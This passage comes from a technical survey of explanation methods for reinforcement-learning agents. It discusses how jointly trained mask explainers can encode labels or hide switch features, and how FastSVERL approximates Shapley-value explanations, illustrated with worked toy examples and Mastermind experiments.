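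On balance, Atrey and colleagues make the stronger argument, though they tested only gradient, perturbation and object-based maps, and only on agents without memory. TSCI's masks might do better on the same tests. The frame-hiding experiments already go further than most of the papers in the survey, because they change the agent's input and measure the effect on its score. The natural next step would be to edit the game's state in *Enduro* to move or remove a single car, then check whether the agent's steering changes if the mask had highlighted that car and stays the same if it had not.

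## When a mask reproduces the action but misstates the reason

A mask that leaves the agent's action unchanged, as TSCI's training favours, can still misrepresent why the agent acted. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Have We Learned to Explain?* from L2X, an explainer that selects the important pixels in images of handwritten digits. When L2X could keep only one pixel per image, a second network still named the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from somewhere else.

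### The mask as a code

L2X trains two networks together. The explainer receives the whole image and chooses which pixels to keep, and the predictor guesses the digit from those pixels. Because both networks are trained to make the guesses accurate, the explainer can classify the image itself and encode the answer in the position of the pixel it keeps, for instance the top-left pixel for every 0 and the pixel next to it for every 1. The predictor learns what each position means and can ignore the pixel's brightness. This code needs only ten of the image's 784 pixel positions, one for each digit.

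Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours this behaviour. Suppose that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as possible labels, and that the penalty rises with every feature kept. The best explainer under this objective then keeps at most one feature per input. An empty mask can also signal a label. BASE-X, a comparison method they built, kept only a few pixels or none for some images of 1s and 7s. When the label is uncertain, different combinations of kept features can represent different sets of label probabilities.

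### The deciding feature that disappears

Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer can keep the cardiac imaging for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the rest. The predictor then infers the troponin result from which one it receives, so troponin never appears in the explanation, although it matters for every patient.

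They prove that, for any rule that works like a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features, the best jointly trained explainer leaves out features that only decide which branch to take. To test this, they generated examples with eleven random numbers, where the sign of the eleventh selected one of two formulas for the label. Across three versions of the task, L2X kept the eleventh number in 24 to 62 per cent of examples, and INVASE, another jointly trained method, kept it in 38 to 47 per cent. The proof implies that neither should ever keep it. The researchers attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed quota of features, which sometimes left room for the eleventh number.

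### Training the predictor on random masks

Their remedy, REAL-X, stops the predictor from learning the explainer's code. Let $x_r$ be an input after a random mask $r$ has kept each feature with probability one half, and $x_s$ the input after the explainer's own mask $s$. The two networks have separate objectives:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\log q_\theta(y\mid x_r),\qquad \max_\varphi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim g_\varphi(x)}\big[\log q_\theta(y\mid x_s)-\lambda|s|\big].$$

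The predictor $q_\theta$ learns only from random masks, whose positions are unrelated to the label, so it has to use the feature values. The explainer $g_\varphi$ then learns to select a small set of features that are informative to this predictor. Explanation methods that estimate Shapley values train networks on random subsets of features for a similar reason.

EVAL-X applies the same idea to testing. It trains a separate evaluator on random masks and measures how well that evaluator predicts the label from the features an explainer keeps. ROAR retrains a model on the explainer's own masked inputs, so the model could learn the code and give L2X a good score. The digit results show how much of each method's accuracy came from the code.

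| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X's second figure is close to guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, the three jointly trained methods fell to between 52 and 54 per cent, which is also close to guessing because about half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

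Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays, and REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08. However, they judged whether the visible regions were sufficient for a diagnosis, not which regions a network had used. In the tests with eleven numbers, 3 to 11 per cent of the features REAL-X kept were irrelevant, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for INVASE.

### An agent that cannot learn the code

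A fixed agent cannot learn a code from the explainer. If it has never trained on single-pixel images, it has not learned to classify one particular pixel as a 7. Jethani and colleagues therefore put Dabkowski and Gal's method and CXPlain in a separate group, because both run the original model, though on masked inputs unlike its training data.

The explainer learns from the agent's responses to masked inputs, so training favors any mask that happens to produce the right action. Suppose the paddle game had a white wall on the right. A mask could leave a ball-sized patch of the wall visible, and the agent might move right as if the patch were the ball.

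Fill-in values cause a more systematic problem, because the agent responds to them as it would to any other reading.

In an example of our own, an agent has two sensors, $a$ and $b$, and a switch, $c$, each equal to 0 or 1. It outputs $a$ if $c=0$ and $b$ if $c=1$. Masking sets hidden values to 0, and the explainer looks for the smallest mask that leaves the output unchanged.

| Switch $c$ | Sensor $a$ | Sensor $b$ | Output | What the agent used | Smallest mask keeps |
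|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | $c$ and $a$ | nothing |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | $c$ and $a$ | $a$ |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | $c$ and $b$ | nothing |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $c$ and $b$ | $c$ and $b$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $c$ and $b$ | $a$ |

When $c=0$, $a=1$ and $b=0$, setting the switch $c$ to 1 would change the output to 0, so the switch is a real cause. But hiding the switch sets it to 0, which is already its value. Leaving it out of the mask therefore doesn't change the output, and it avoids the penalty for keeping it.

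The last row is worse because the mask can keep the wrong sensor. With $c=1$, the agent reads sensor $b$ and ignores $a$. If the mask keeps only $a$, the hidden switch $c$ becomes 0, so the agent reads $a$ instead and still outputs 1. This mask also gets a lower penalty than the correct one, which has to keep two values.

The masks reproduce the output for all eight possible inputs, but only one mask is correct. The other seven leave out the switch. Neither more training nor a separate search for each input would help, because these are the best masks under the objective and the amortisation gap is zero.

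CXPlain, which hides one feature at a time, makes a different mistake in the last row. There, $b$ is the only feature that changes the output when hidden, so it gets all the credit. CXPlain therefore identifies the right sensor but still omits the switch.

### Filling the gaps with random values

Filling in the hidden values with 1 wouldn't expose the wrong mask, because every hidden value in the last row is already 1, so the output stays the same. We need a mixture of values to see the error.

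Suppose instead that each hidden value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Keeping only $a$ in the last row now gives the right output three times out of four, and fails when $b=0$ and $c=1$. Keeping $b$ and $c$ always works. If a wrong output adds 1 to the loss and each kept value adds $\beta$, the mask with only $a$ has an expected loss of $\tfrac14+\beta$ and the correct mask has a loss of $2\beta$. The correct mask is better whenever $\beta$ is below $\tfrac14$.

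At such penalties, random filling gives a unique correct mask on the four inputs where the sensors differ. On the four where they agree, the switch cannot affect the output, so keeping both sensors guarantees the output just as keeping the switch and the active sensor does. The two masks score the same, so we cannot tell from the score which sensor the agent read.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies how fill-in values affect jointly trained networks. It describes a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on coffee and iced drinks above it. The explainer can set the temperature to 0 on every warm day, and the predictor learns that 0 means warm. The predictor has to learn this meaning, whereas 0 has a meaning for our switch agent before any explainer exists.

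They prove that this trick can hide a switch at least as often as its more common position occurs. If both positions are equally likely, it can hide the switch at least 50 per cent of the time. Such a solution exists and scores better than the intended one, though training may not find it. In their tests, INVASE identified the switch about 51 per cent of the time and L2X about 58 per cent. REAL-X and their own method, also called Hide&Seek, each had a median of 100 per cent.

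Hide&Seek trains the explainer and the predictor together but replaces hidden values with random draws from the data. This cuts a typical run from 76 seconds with REAL-X to 5. However, drawing each feature separately can produce inputs that never occur, as with the ball and the lamp. On credit-card data with strongly correlated features and age as the switch, 28 to 39 per cent of the features Hide&Seek kept were irrelevant.

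### Evidence chosen to fit the answer

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) claim that REAL-X still leaks information. Their definition of leakage is stricter than the idea of a code. An explainer has no leakage if the probability of keeping a set of features depends only on the values of those features, not on the correct label or the values of the hidden features.

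We can use one of their illustrations, in which the label is the sum of two random bits, to show how REAL-X might break this rule. A predictor trained on random masks learns to predict the average, 1, when it receives neither bit and the exact sum when it receives both. If the explainer keeps both bits when they are equal and neither when they differ, every prediction is exactly right, with an average of one bit kept out of two. The predictor has learned no code, but the explainer has used the answer to choose the mask, hiding the bits whenever the default guess is correct. For the bits 1 and 0, its explanation would be that neither mattered.

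To look for leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues used a task with ten binary features and gave every method all 1,024 possible inputs. They estimated the highest accuracy an explainer without leakage could reach for any number of kept features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the formula for the label uses all ten.

Ellinson and colleagues, by contrast, list REAL-X as free of leakage. They do not cite the 2024 paper, and by "free of leakage" they mean only that the predictor cannot exploit the pattern of hidden features, which is probably true of REAL-X. They also argue that leakage is impossible in an ideal version of Hide&Seek, where the random draws are consistent with the features kept, but they treat the set of kept features as fixed in advance. In the two-bit example, the bits are equal in half of the original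 inputs and in three quarters after filling, so a predictor could still learn something from the explainer's choices.

EVAL-X can miss this problem too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations of film-review classifications by picking words strongly associated with the label the classifier had predicted, using nothing else from the classifier. With ten words per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was as high as 83.7 per cent, above the cutoff for detecting an encoded answer. Words typical of a label predict that label whether or not they influenced the classifier.

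Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define the general problem in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which inputs it selected helps predict the label even when the values of those inputs are already known. They prove that ROAR, EVAL-X and a third score, FRESH, do not reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it, and propose STRIPE-X, a score that does. A later version of the paper reports that a language model's explanations of sentiment still encoded the label when the prompt asked for explanations without encoding.

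Methods that explain one chosen class can have a related bias. *Don't be fooled* shows that these methods, including SHAP and LIME, can give low scores to evidence against that class. For example, a full discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain" might imply a 55 per cent chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80 per cent.

An explanation of the paddle agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent's probability of moving right is 0.80 on the full screen and 0.95 after a mask hides something that favoured left. A loss that only rewards a high probability of moving right would be lower for the masked screen. *Don't be fooled* recommends comparing the whole distribution of outputs, which would penalise this mask. TSCI already makes this comparison for the action probabilities.

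### A guarantee and what it covers

Oosterhuis and colleagues also propose an explainer, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), and prove that it has no leakage. SUWR starts with every feature hidden. It reveals one, uses the revealed value to choose the next, and continues until it chooses to stop. It can never hide a revealed feature again. It has no access to the hidden values when it makes a choice, so they cannot affect the result.

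For the switch agent, SUWR would learn to reveal $c$ first and then $a$ or $b$, depending on the value of $c$, which is how the agent chooses its output. In tests with eleven numbers like those above, SUWR always kept the deciding feature.

The first choice has to be the same for every input, however, because SUWR has not yet received any of the input. On a paddle screen, it may have to reveal many empty patches before it finds the ball, and each one takes another pass through the network. Avoiding leakage doesn't always require such a search. If every screen has exactly one ball, an explainer can process the whole screen and keep only the patch with the ball without leakage, since that patch implies there is no ball elsewhere.

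The guarantee also concerns SUWR's own predictor, which receives only the revealed features, while a fixed agent receives the whole screen. Researchers could train the predictor to imitate the agent, but the guarantee would then apply to the imitation and might not hold for the agent. SUWR is a good design for a new classifier but less useful for explaining an existing agent.

### Tests for a mask explainer

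Researchers should first test an explainer on an agent whose workings are known. The switch agent is small enough to check on all eight inputs, and the tasks with eleven numbers are a larger version. The test should measure how often the explainer keeps the switch and identifies the right sensor. It should use the same fill-in value and size penalty as the real application, because both affect which mask scores best.

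The next test on the real agent, which requires only queries, is to refill the hidden parts many times with pieces of other recorded screens and count how often the action stays the same. With random values, the wrong mask from the last row of our table would fail a quarter of the time, but filling the hidden parts with a single constant might never reveal the problem. Mixed screens may also confuse the agent, so it is sensible to repeat the test with replacements that fit the visible part.

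The experimenter should also change visible and hidden objects one at a time, preferably by editing the game's state as Atrey and colleagues did. When $a=b=c=1$, changing the visible sensor $a$ leaves the output at 1, but changing the hidden sensor $b$ turns it into 0. These two extra runs are enough to show that the mask keeps the wrong sensor visible. Changing only the switch doesn't affect the output here because the sensors agree, so the test must include inputs where they differ.

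We can test whether the mask's shape is driving the action by placing the mask over a different screen. A mask around a ball on the right naturally goes with moving right, so a link between its position and the action doesn't show that the mask encodes the action. If we put the same mask over a screen where the ball is on the left, the visible area contains no ball, and the agent should act much as it does when the whole screen is hidden. If it still moves right more often than that, the mask's outline or something else in the visible area is affecting the action.

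Finally, the masked screen should reproduce all the agent's action probabilities and so preserve its uncertainty. A mask that raises the probability of moving right from 0.80 to 0.95 fails this requirement.

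## FastSVERL, Shapley values for a reinforcement learning agent

Unlike a mask, Shapley values give each feature a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to a fixed total. Computing them exactly takes too long for most agents, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains networks to predict them. Its system, FastSVERL, uses the training method from *FastSHAP* and extends it to questions that arise only for agents, such as which features helped the agent earn its reward.

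### Dividing credit between two features

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. In an explanation of an agent, the players are the features and their joint earnings are the probability of an action.

A screen in the paddle game might have two features, the ball's position and the paddle's position. An observer who has watched the agent for a long time but can't see this screen expects the agent to move right with probability 0.5. Learning only the ball's position raises this estimate to 0.8. Learning only the paddle's position leaves it at 0.5, and learning both raises it to 0.9. The amount each feature adds therefore depends on the order in which the observer learns them.

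| Order | Ball adds | Paddle adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ball first | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Paddle first | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The two values add up to 0.4, the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9. With $n$ features in a set $F$, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big],$$

where $v(C)$ is the estimate from the features in $C$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

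Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total; features that always make the same difference get equal shares; a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing; and if two games are mixed, the shares mix in the same proportions. These conditions don't determine how to choose $v$, which is most of the difficulty for an agent.

The switch agent, which outputs sensor $a$ if $c=0$ and sensor $b$ if $c=1$, shows how Shapley values differ from masks. If all eight inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.5, and the Shapley values for two of the inputs are as follows.

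| Input | Output | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0,\ a=1,\ b=0$ | 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| $c=1,\ a=1,\ b=1$ | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 |

On the first input, the smallest mask left out the switch, but the Shapley values give it half of the total. On the second, the mask kept the wrong sensor, but the Shapley values give most of the credit to the right one, $b$. The switch gets zero there, which is reasonable because flipping it would not change the output. Sensor $a$ gets 0.125 even though the agent ignored it, because $a=1$ gives an observer who doesn't yet know the switch a reason to expect an output of 1. Shapley values therefore don't show what the agent used on this input.

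### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

FastSVERL is based on a theory called SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three things one might explain about an agent, each with its own $v$.

The first is behaviour, the probability of an action. Here $v(C)$ is the average of this probability over the states the agent visits that match the current state on the features in $C$, weighted by how often the agent is in each. The second is the outcome, the expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of future rewards. Here $v(C)$ is the expected return when the agent draws its action in the current state from the averaged probabilities but has its full observation in every other state. The third is the prediction, an estimate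 of the return made by the agent or an onlooker. Here $v(C)$ is the estimate averaged over matching states, as for behaviour, and the agent's actions don't change.

The paper's main example is a self-driving vehicle that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives +10. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map and ends the episode.

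| Junction | What the values explain | Neither feature known | Both known | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

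The first sign affects which way the vehicle turns but not its reward. At the second junction, a vehicle that turned at random would get 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4, so the sign there raises the expected reward by 5.

Mixing up the targets can produce a misleading explanation. Beechey and colleagues analyse a position in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) where the agent must block its opponent's line. Both players are perfect, so every state leads to a draw. The outcome values correctly give the most credit to the opponent's two marks, since the agent might not block without them. The prediction values are all zero because the predicted result is a draw whatever is on the board. Several earlier papers applied SHAP to an agent's value estimates, which in this position would make it look as if nothing on the board mattered.

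A feature's overall importance cannot be measured by averaging its behaviour values over all the states the agent visits, because that average is always exactly zero. The values measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, so the positive and negative ones cancel. Averaging their magnitudes would avoid this.

### Two networks in place of the sum

An exact Shapley value requires $v(C)$ for every set of features, which means 256 sets for 8 features, 32,768 for 15 and about 69 billion for 36. Each $v(C)$ is itself an average over states. FastSVERL replaces both calculations with trained networks.

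The first network, the policy model, estimates the agent's action probabilities when some features are missing. For each training example, the algorithm draws a state $s$ from the agent's experience and a random set $C$, then replaces every feature outside $C$ with a placeholder value that never occurs in play. The network $\hat\pi$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\,\big|\pi(s,a)-\hat\pi(s,a\mid C)\big|^2 .$$

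The network cannot match $\pi(s,a)$ exactly, because many states look the same once features are missing. Suppose the ball is on the right, and the agent moves right with probability 0.95 for half of the paddle positions and 0.65 for the other half. If the network receives only the ball's position, its best output is the mean of the two probabilities, 0.8, which is the $v(C)$ that SVERL requires. As in REAL-X, the random sets keep the network from learning a code.

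In this design, only the new network receives placeholders. Unlike CXPlain and TSCI, FastSVERL runs the agent only on states the agent has visited. It doesn't need the agent's gradients or internal values.

The second network outputs the Shapley values. It uses a fact that FastSHAP introduced to amortised explanation: Shapley values are the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. The network $\hat\phi$ minimises

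$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\,\Big|v(C)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\Big|^2 ,$$

where the policy model supplies $v(C)$, and the algorithm draws very small and very large sets more often than medium-sized ones. Training needs no finished Shapley values as labels, whereas Covert and colleagues use noisy ones.

For the ball and the paddle, only two sets matter, each with one feature. The loss is $\tfrac12(0.3-\hat\phi_1)^2+\tfrac12(0-\hat\phi_2)^2$, so the network learns 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.3, but the total should be 0.4. FastSVERL divides the shortfall equally, adding 0.05 to each and giving the correct values, 0.35 and 0.05. Beechey and Şimşek show that this works for any number of features if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best solution. As with GRAIL-FAST, a correct total does not guarantee correct shares if training does not reach that solution.

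### Explaining the return

Outcome explanations are harder because each $v(C)$ is an expected return, and estimating one is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. Each pair of a state and a feature set requires solving a separate problem, so even the smallest code-breaking game in the paper, with 53 states and 8 features, has 13,568 problems.

Beechey and Şimşek combine them with a conditioned policy, which takes the state to explain, $s_e$, and the set $C$ as extra inputs. This policy draws its action from the policy model's probabilities for $C$ in $s_e$, and acts as the agent would in every other state. A single value network $V(s\mid s_e,C)$ learns the return for every pair of $s_e$ and $C$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves $V(s\mid s_e,C)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s'\mid s_e,C)$.

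The data can come from new games played with the conditioned policy, but this is very wasteful in a large game because the policy differs from the agent's own only when play reaches $s_e$. The alternative is to learn the value of each action from stored steps of the agent's training, then average these values using the policy model's probabilities. This second method converged faster in tests, and Beechey and Şimşek used it for their larger games.

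Some games make the problem much easier. In a code-breaking game, each guess adds a row to the board, so no state can occur twice in an episode. Once the agent leaves $s_e$, the rest of the game is ordinary play, and

$$v(C)=\sum_a \hat\pi(s_e,a\mid C)\,q(s_e,a),$$

where $q(s_e,a)$ is the agent's usual expected return after action $a$. Many agents already have an estimate of $q$, and with it the conditioned policy is unnecessary. It matters only when the agent can return to the same state. Among the games where the paper compares outcome explanations with exact values, that is possible only in a gridworld with seven states.

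### Accuracy in small games

Most of the tests use Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden code of letters. After each guess, two clues give the number of correct letters in the right place and the number of correct letters in the wrong place. The features are the letters and clues on the board. The agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn the expected return of each action.

The smallest version, Mastermind-222, has two-letter codes, a two-letter alphabet and two guesses. It has only 8 features and 53 states, so exact values can be computed. The policy model, the outcome value network and the outcome Shapley network all reached a mean squared error below 0.01, averaged over 20 runs. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1, which would be tolerable for the ball's 0.35 but would make the paddle's 0.05 meaningless. However, 0.01 is an upper bound,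 and the real errors may be much smaller.

Errors also passed from one network to the next. Beechey and Şimşek trained each later network twice, once on exact inputs and once on the earlier network's output, and the second version always ended up less accurate. An outcome explanation depends on three networks in a row, so it is the most exposed to these errors. Behaviour and prediction explanations showed the same pattern in Mastermind-333, which has 15 features and over 100,000 states, about the largest version for which exact values can feasibly be computed.

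Beechey and Şimşek measured how training grows with the size of the game using Hypercube, a grid with $n$ dimensions and $l$ positions along each side. It has $n$ features and $l^n$ states. With the number of features fixed, the training needed to reach a loss of 0.01 grew roughly as a power of the number of states. With the number of states fixed, adding features made little difference. They conclude that the amount of training needed depends more on the number of states than on the number of features.

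This is encouraging, since the computation needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features. But adding features usually adds states too. Adding one dimension to a grid with four positions a side multiplies the number of states by four, so in practice more features will probably still require more computation.

### What convergence shows in large games

The largest version has 36 features and at least $2.8\times10^{11}$ states. Exact values are impossible to compute at that size, so Beechey and Şimşek checked whether training converged, how consistently it did so over 10 runs, and how long it took. The results for behaviour explanations were as follows.

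| Features | States (at least) | Updates, policy model | Updates, Shapley network | Final loss, policy model | Final loss, Shapley network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $4.3\times10^7$ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million | 0.0038 | 0.0013 |
| 30 | $3.5\times10^9$ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million | 0.0036 | 0.0010 |
| 36 | $2.8\times10^{11}$ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million | 0.0037 | 0.0019 |

The number of updates hardly changed while the number of states grew several thousand times. Hypercube's worse-looking results aren't directly comparable, because training there had to reach a fixed loss. Here it only had to stop improving, which can happen while the network is still wrong. A trained agent also visits only a tiny fraction of the possible boards.

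The losses are small partly because most of the probabilities being predicted are zero. These games have 81 possible codes, and an agent that always picks one of them gives the other 80 a probability of zero. A policy model that output 1/81 for every code, whatever was on the board, would have a loss of about 0.012. The trained model's loss is 0.0037, about a third of that. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the model has to predict the action with features missing.

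Beechey and Şimşek caution that these losses do not measure accuracy. A low loss for the Shapley network means only that it matches the policy model, which may itself be wrong. A high loss is ambiguous too. In an example from Beechey and colleagues' paper, a parliament has parties with 49, 49 and 2 seats, and any two of them can pass a law, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Trained on this game, the Shapley network would learn 0.4 for each party, and the correction would reduce that to 1/3. Its loss would still be 0.1, because no set of individual contributions can express that it takes two parties to win. The outcome explanations for the three large games ended with Shapley losses of 0.16, 0.63 and 0.76. These values might reflect strong interactions between clues, a larger range of possible returns or poor training, and the loss alone does not show which.

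The paper includes one explanation from the largest game. The code has four letters, each A, B or C, and the agent has made four guesses and is about to try CCCB. The explanation gives most of the credit to guesses 2 to 4 and almost none to guess 1. Beechey and Şimşek find this logical because guesses 2 to 4 alone are enough to deduce that the code consists of one B and three Cs.

The first guess is still needed, though. Guesses 2 to 4 were CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and their clues leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. The first guess, AACA, had one letter in the right place and none in the wrong place, so the third letter must be C, which leaves only CCCB.

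The explainer may have been inaccurate here, or the agent may have chosen between the two codes without using the first clue. The low value may also be correct by SVERL's definition. If this agent makes guesses 2 to 4 only after that first clue, an observer who knows those guesses learns nothing more from the clue. The published explanation is consistent with all three possibilities, and it also seemed to fit a mistaken account of the game.

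The experiments do not give a break-even point either. Beechey and Şimşek present them as illustrations and did not record the computing time of each one, tune the networks or compare FastSVERL with rival methods. A comparison with ordinary sampling, which needs no training, would be especially useful.

### Learning from old logs

FastSVERL's training states should be ones that the current agent visits. If running the agent is expensive or risky, the only data may be a log from its own training, when it played differently. Beechey and Şimşek reweight the logged examples using importance sampling, a standard way to correct for data from the wrong distribution. If an older policy $\pi_t$ took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, that example gets the weight

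$$w_t=\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)} .$$

If the current agent takes an action with probability 0.9 and the old agent took it with probability 0.25, that action gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. The log therefore has to include the old agent's action probabilities as well as the states and actions, and the current agent must still be available to query on the logged states.

In Mastermind-222, the policy model had a lower error when trained on the weighted log than on the unweighted log, but it was still less accurate than when trained on fresh data. Weighting cannot add states that are missing from the log.

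It is a little surprising that the weights help at all, because they leave each state's importance unchanged on average and only add noise. The exact correction would compare how often the current agent reaches a state with how often the state appears in the log. Those frequencies are unknown, so the method compares action probabilities instead. Suppose the old agent took one action with probability 0.25 and another with probability 0.75, while the current agent takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are then 3.6 and 0.133, and the average weight for the state is $0.25\times3.6+0.75\times0.133=1$. The average is 1 in every state where the old agent could have taken any action.

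The benefit probably comes from a further step, which divides the weights in each training batch by their sum. Suppose a batch has two examples, one from a policy like the current one, with a weight of 1, and one from a very different policy, with a weight of 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Both weights average 1, but after the division the second example's average share is only about 9 per cent. The division therefore gives more influence to data from policies similar to the current one. This fits the results in the seven-state gridworld, where the undivided weights did worse than no weights and the divided ones did best. If this explanation is right, training on the most recent part of the log might work about as well, without requiring the old probabilities.

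### Keeping up with a changing agent

FastSVERL's networks train by gradient descent, so they can continue from their current weights when the agent changes, whereas a sampling method has to start again. Beechey and Şimşek tested this in Mastermind-222 by training a DQN agent and its prediction explainer at the same time. They varied the number of explainer updates per agent update from 1 to 50.

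The error started low in every case because an untrained agent ignores the features, so the correct values are all near zero, and an untrained explainer also outputs values near zero. When the agent's returns rose sharply, the error jumped at ratios of 1:1 and 2:1. At 10:1 and 50:1, it stayed relatively low throughout.

The explainer was thus least reliable while the agent was changing fastest, which is when developers would most want to know what it was learning. Avoiding this takes a lot of extra training. With ten explainer updates for each agent update, the explainer accounts for 91 per cent of all updates, and with fifty it accounts for 98 per cent. For an agent that is already in use and changes only occasionally, it makes more sense to update the explainer repeatedly after each new version, then measure its error again before relying on its explanations.

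### Training without the policy model

Beechey and Şimşek also tried leaving out the policy model. Whenever training the Shapley network requires $v(C)$, the algorithm picks one recorded state that matches the current one on the features in $C$ and uses the agent's action probability there. In the paddle example, this gives 0.95 half the time and 0.65 the other half. The squared loss averages these to 0.8, as it averages out noisy labels.

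In Mastermind-222, this version finished training before the standard version had trained its policy model, so it roughly halved the total training. It was also as accurate as a network trained on exact values of $v(C)$, because it used no policy model that could introduce errors. It saved little training for outcome explanations, where most of the training is for the value network.

The savings may not carry over to large games. With 36 features, a set $C$ that contains 30 of them may match only one recorded state, the current one. The sampled probability then equals the agent's probability with all 36 features known, so the explainer would learn that the other six add nothing. With continuous features such as exact positions, two states almost never match. Beechey and Şimşek recognise that recorded states cover large spaces only sparsely and suggest using a learned model to generate matching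 states, but this would again require training an extra network.

The same problem limits what FastSVERL could do for the paddle agent. All the experiments use short lists of discrete features. To explain an agent that receives pixels, somebody would first have to extract the positions of the ball and the paddle, and probably round them.

### A statistical answer to a causal question

Beechey and colleagues state that SVERL's values measure statistical contributions and do not reveal causal mechanisms. In the road-sign example, they say that the vehicle follows the arrows and does not use the distances. Yet at each junction the distance gets half of the credit for the turn, because in the vehicle's experience 10 miles always comes with an arrow to the right. If somebody repainted the first sign to read 2 miles, the vehicle would still turn right.

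Beechey and colleagues also work through the calculation for a vehicle that turns at random when it cannot see the arrow. Here the direction gets all the credit. But SVERL's standard $v$ produces the same values whether or not the vehicle uses the distance, because the vehicle behaves identically in both cases on the roads it travels.

Janzing and colleagues recommend instead filling in missing features without regard to the others, which would give the distance a Shapley value of zero. Beechey and colleagues accept that SVERL can work this way but prefer not to, because it can produce impossible states, where the agent's response is hard to interpret. They also argue that neural networks use nearly every feature to some degree, so it is seldom important to give an unused feature exactly zero.

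The first reason is serious, especially for a game like Mastermind, where most random boards are self-contradictory. The second is weak, because although a network might use the distance very slightly, that would not justify giving it half of the credit. Filling in features independently is better for finding out what the agent responds to, wherever the mixed states make sense. SVERL's standard choice is suited to finding out which facts about the situation would let an observer predict the agent.

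The choice also affects how much access to the agent FastSVERL needs. FastSVERL can learn from logged states because its standard $v$ doesn't depend on what the agent would do in states it has not visited. For the same reason, it cannot separate the effect of the arrow from that of the distance, or the effect of the ball from that of the lamp that lights on its side, without querying the agent on new combinations.

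Outcome explanations are partly causal. They measure how the return changes when the agent's action probabilities are changed in one state, so the step from action to return is a real intervention on the agent's behaviour. The step from features to action is still statistical. At the second junction, the vehicle would lose 10 points by taking the wrong turn, but the distance gets credit for preventing that turn even if the vehicle never uses the distance.

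Beechey and colleagues suggest an extension that would use a causal model of the features to give credit to a source instead of its effects. The ball would then get all the credit and the lamp none. This is correct for an agent that follows the ball, but an agent that follows only the lamp would get the same explanation. Even with a causal model of the game, experiments on the agent are still needed to find out which one it follows.

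### Stories that fit the numbers

Neither paper tests whether the explanations help people. Both call for user studies, and Beechey and colleagues warn that readers tend to build causal stories around the values. As an example, they cite their own 2023 paper, in which they accidentally swapped the values for the horizontal and vertical coordinates in a taxi game and still wrote an interpretation of them. They later described that interpretation as "not entirely incorrect", but it rested on only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages.

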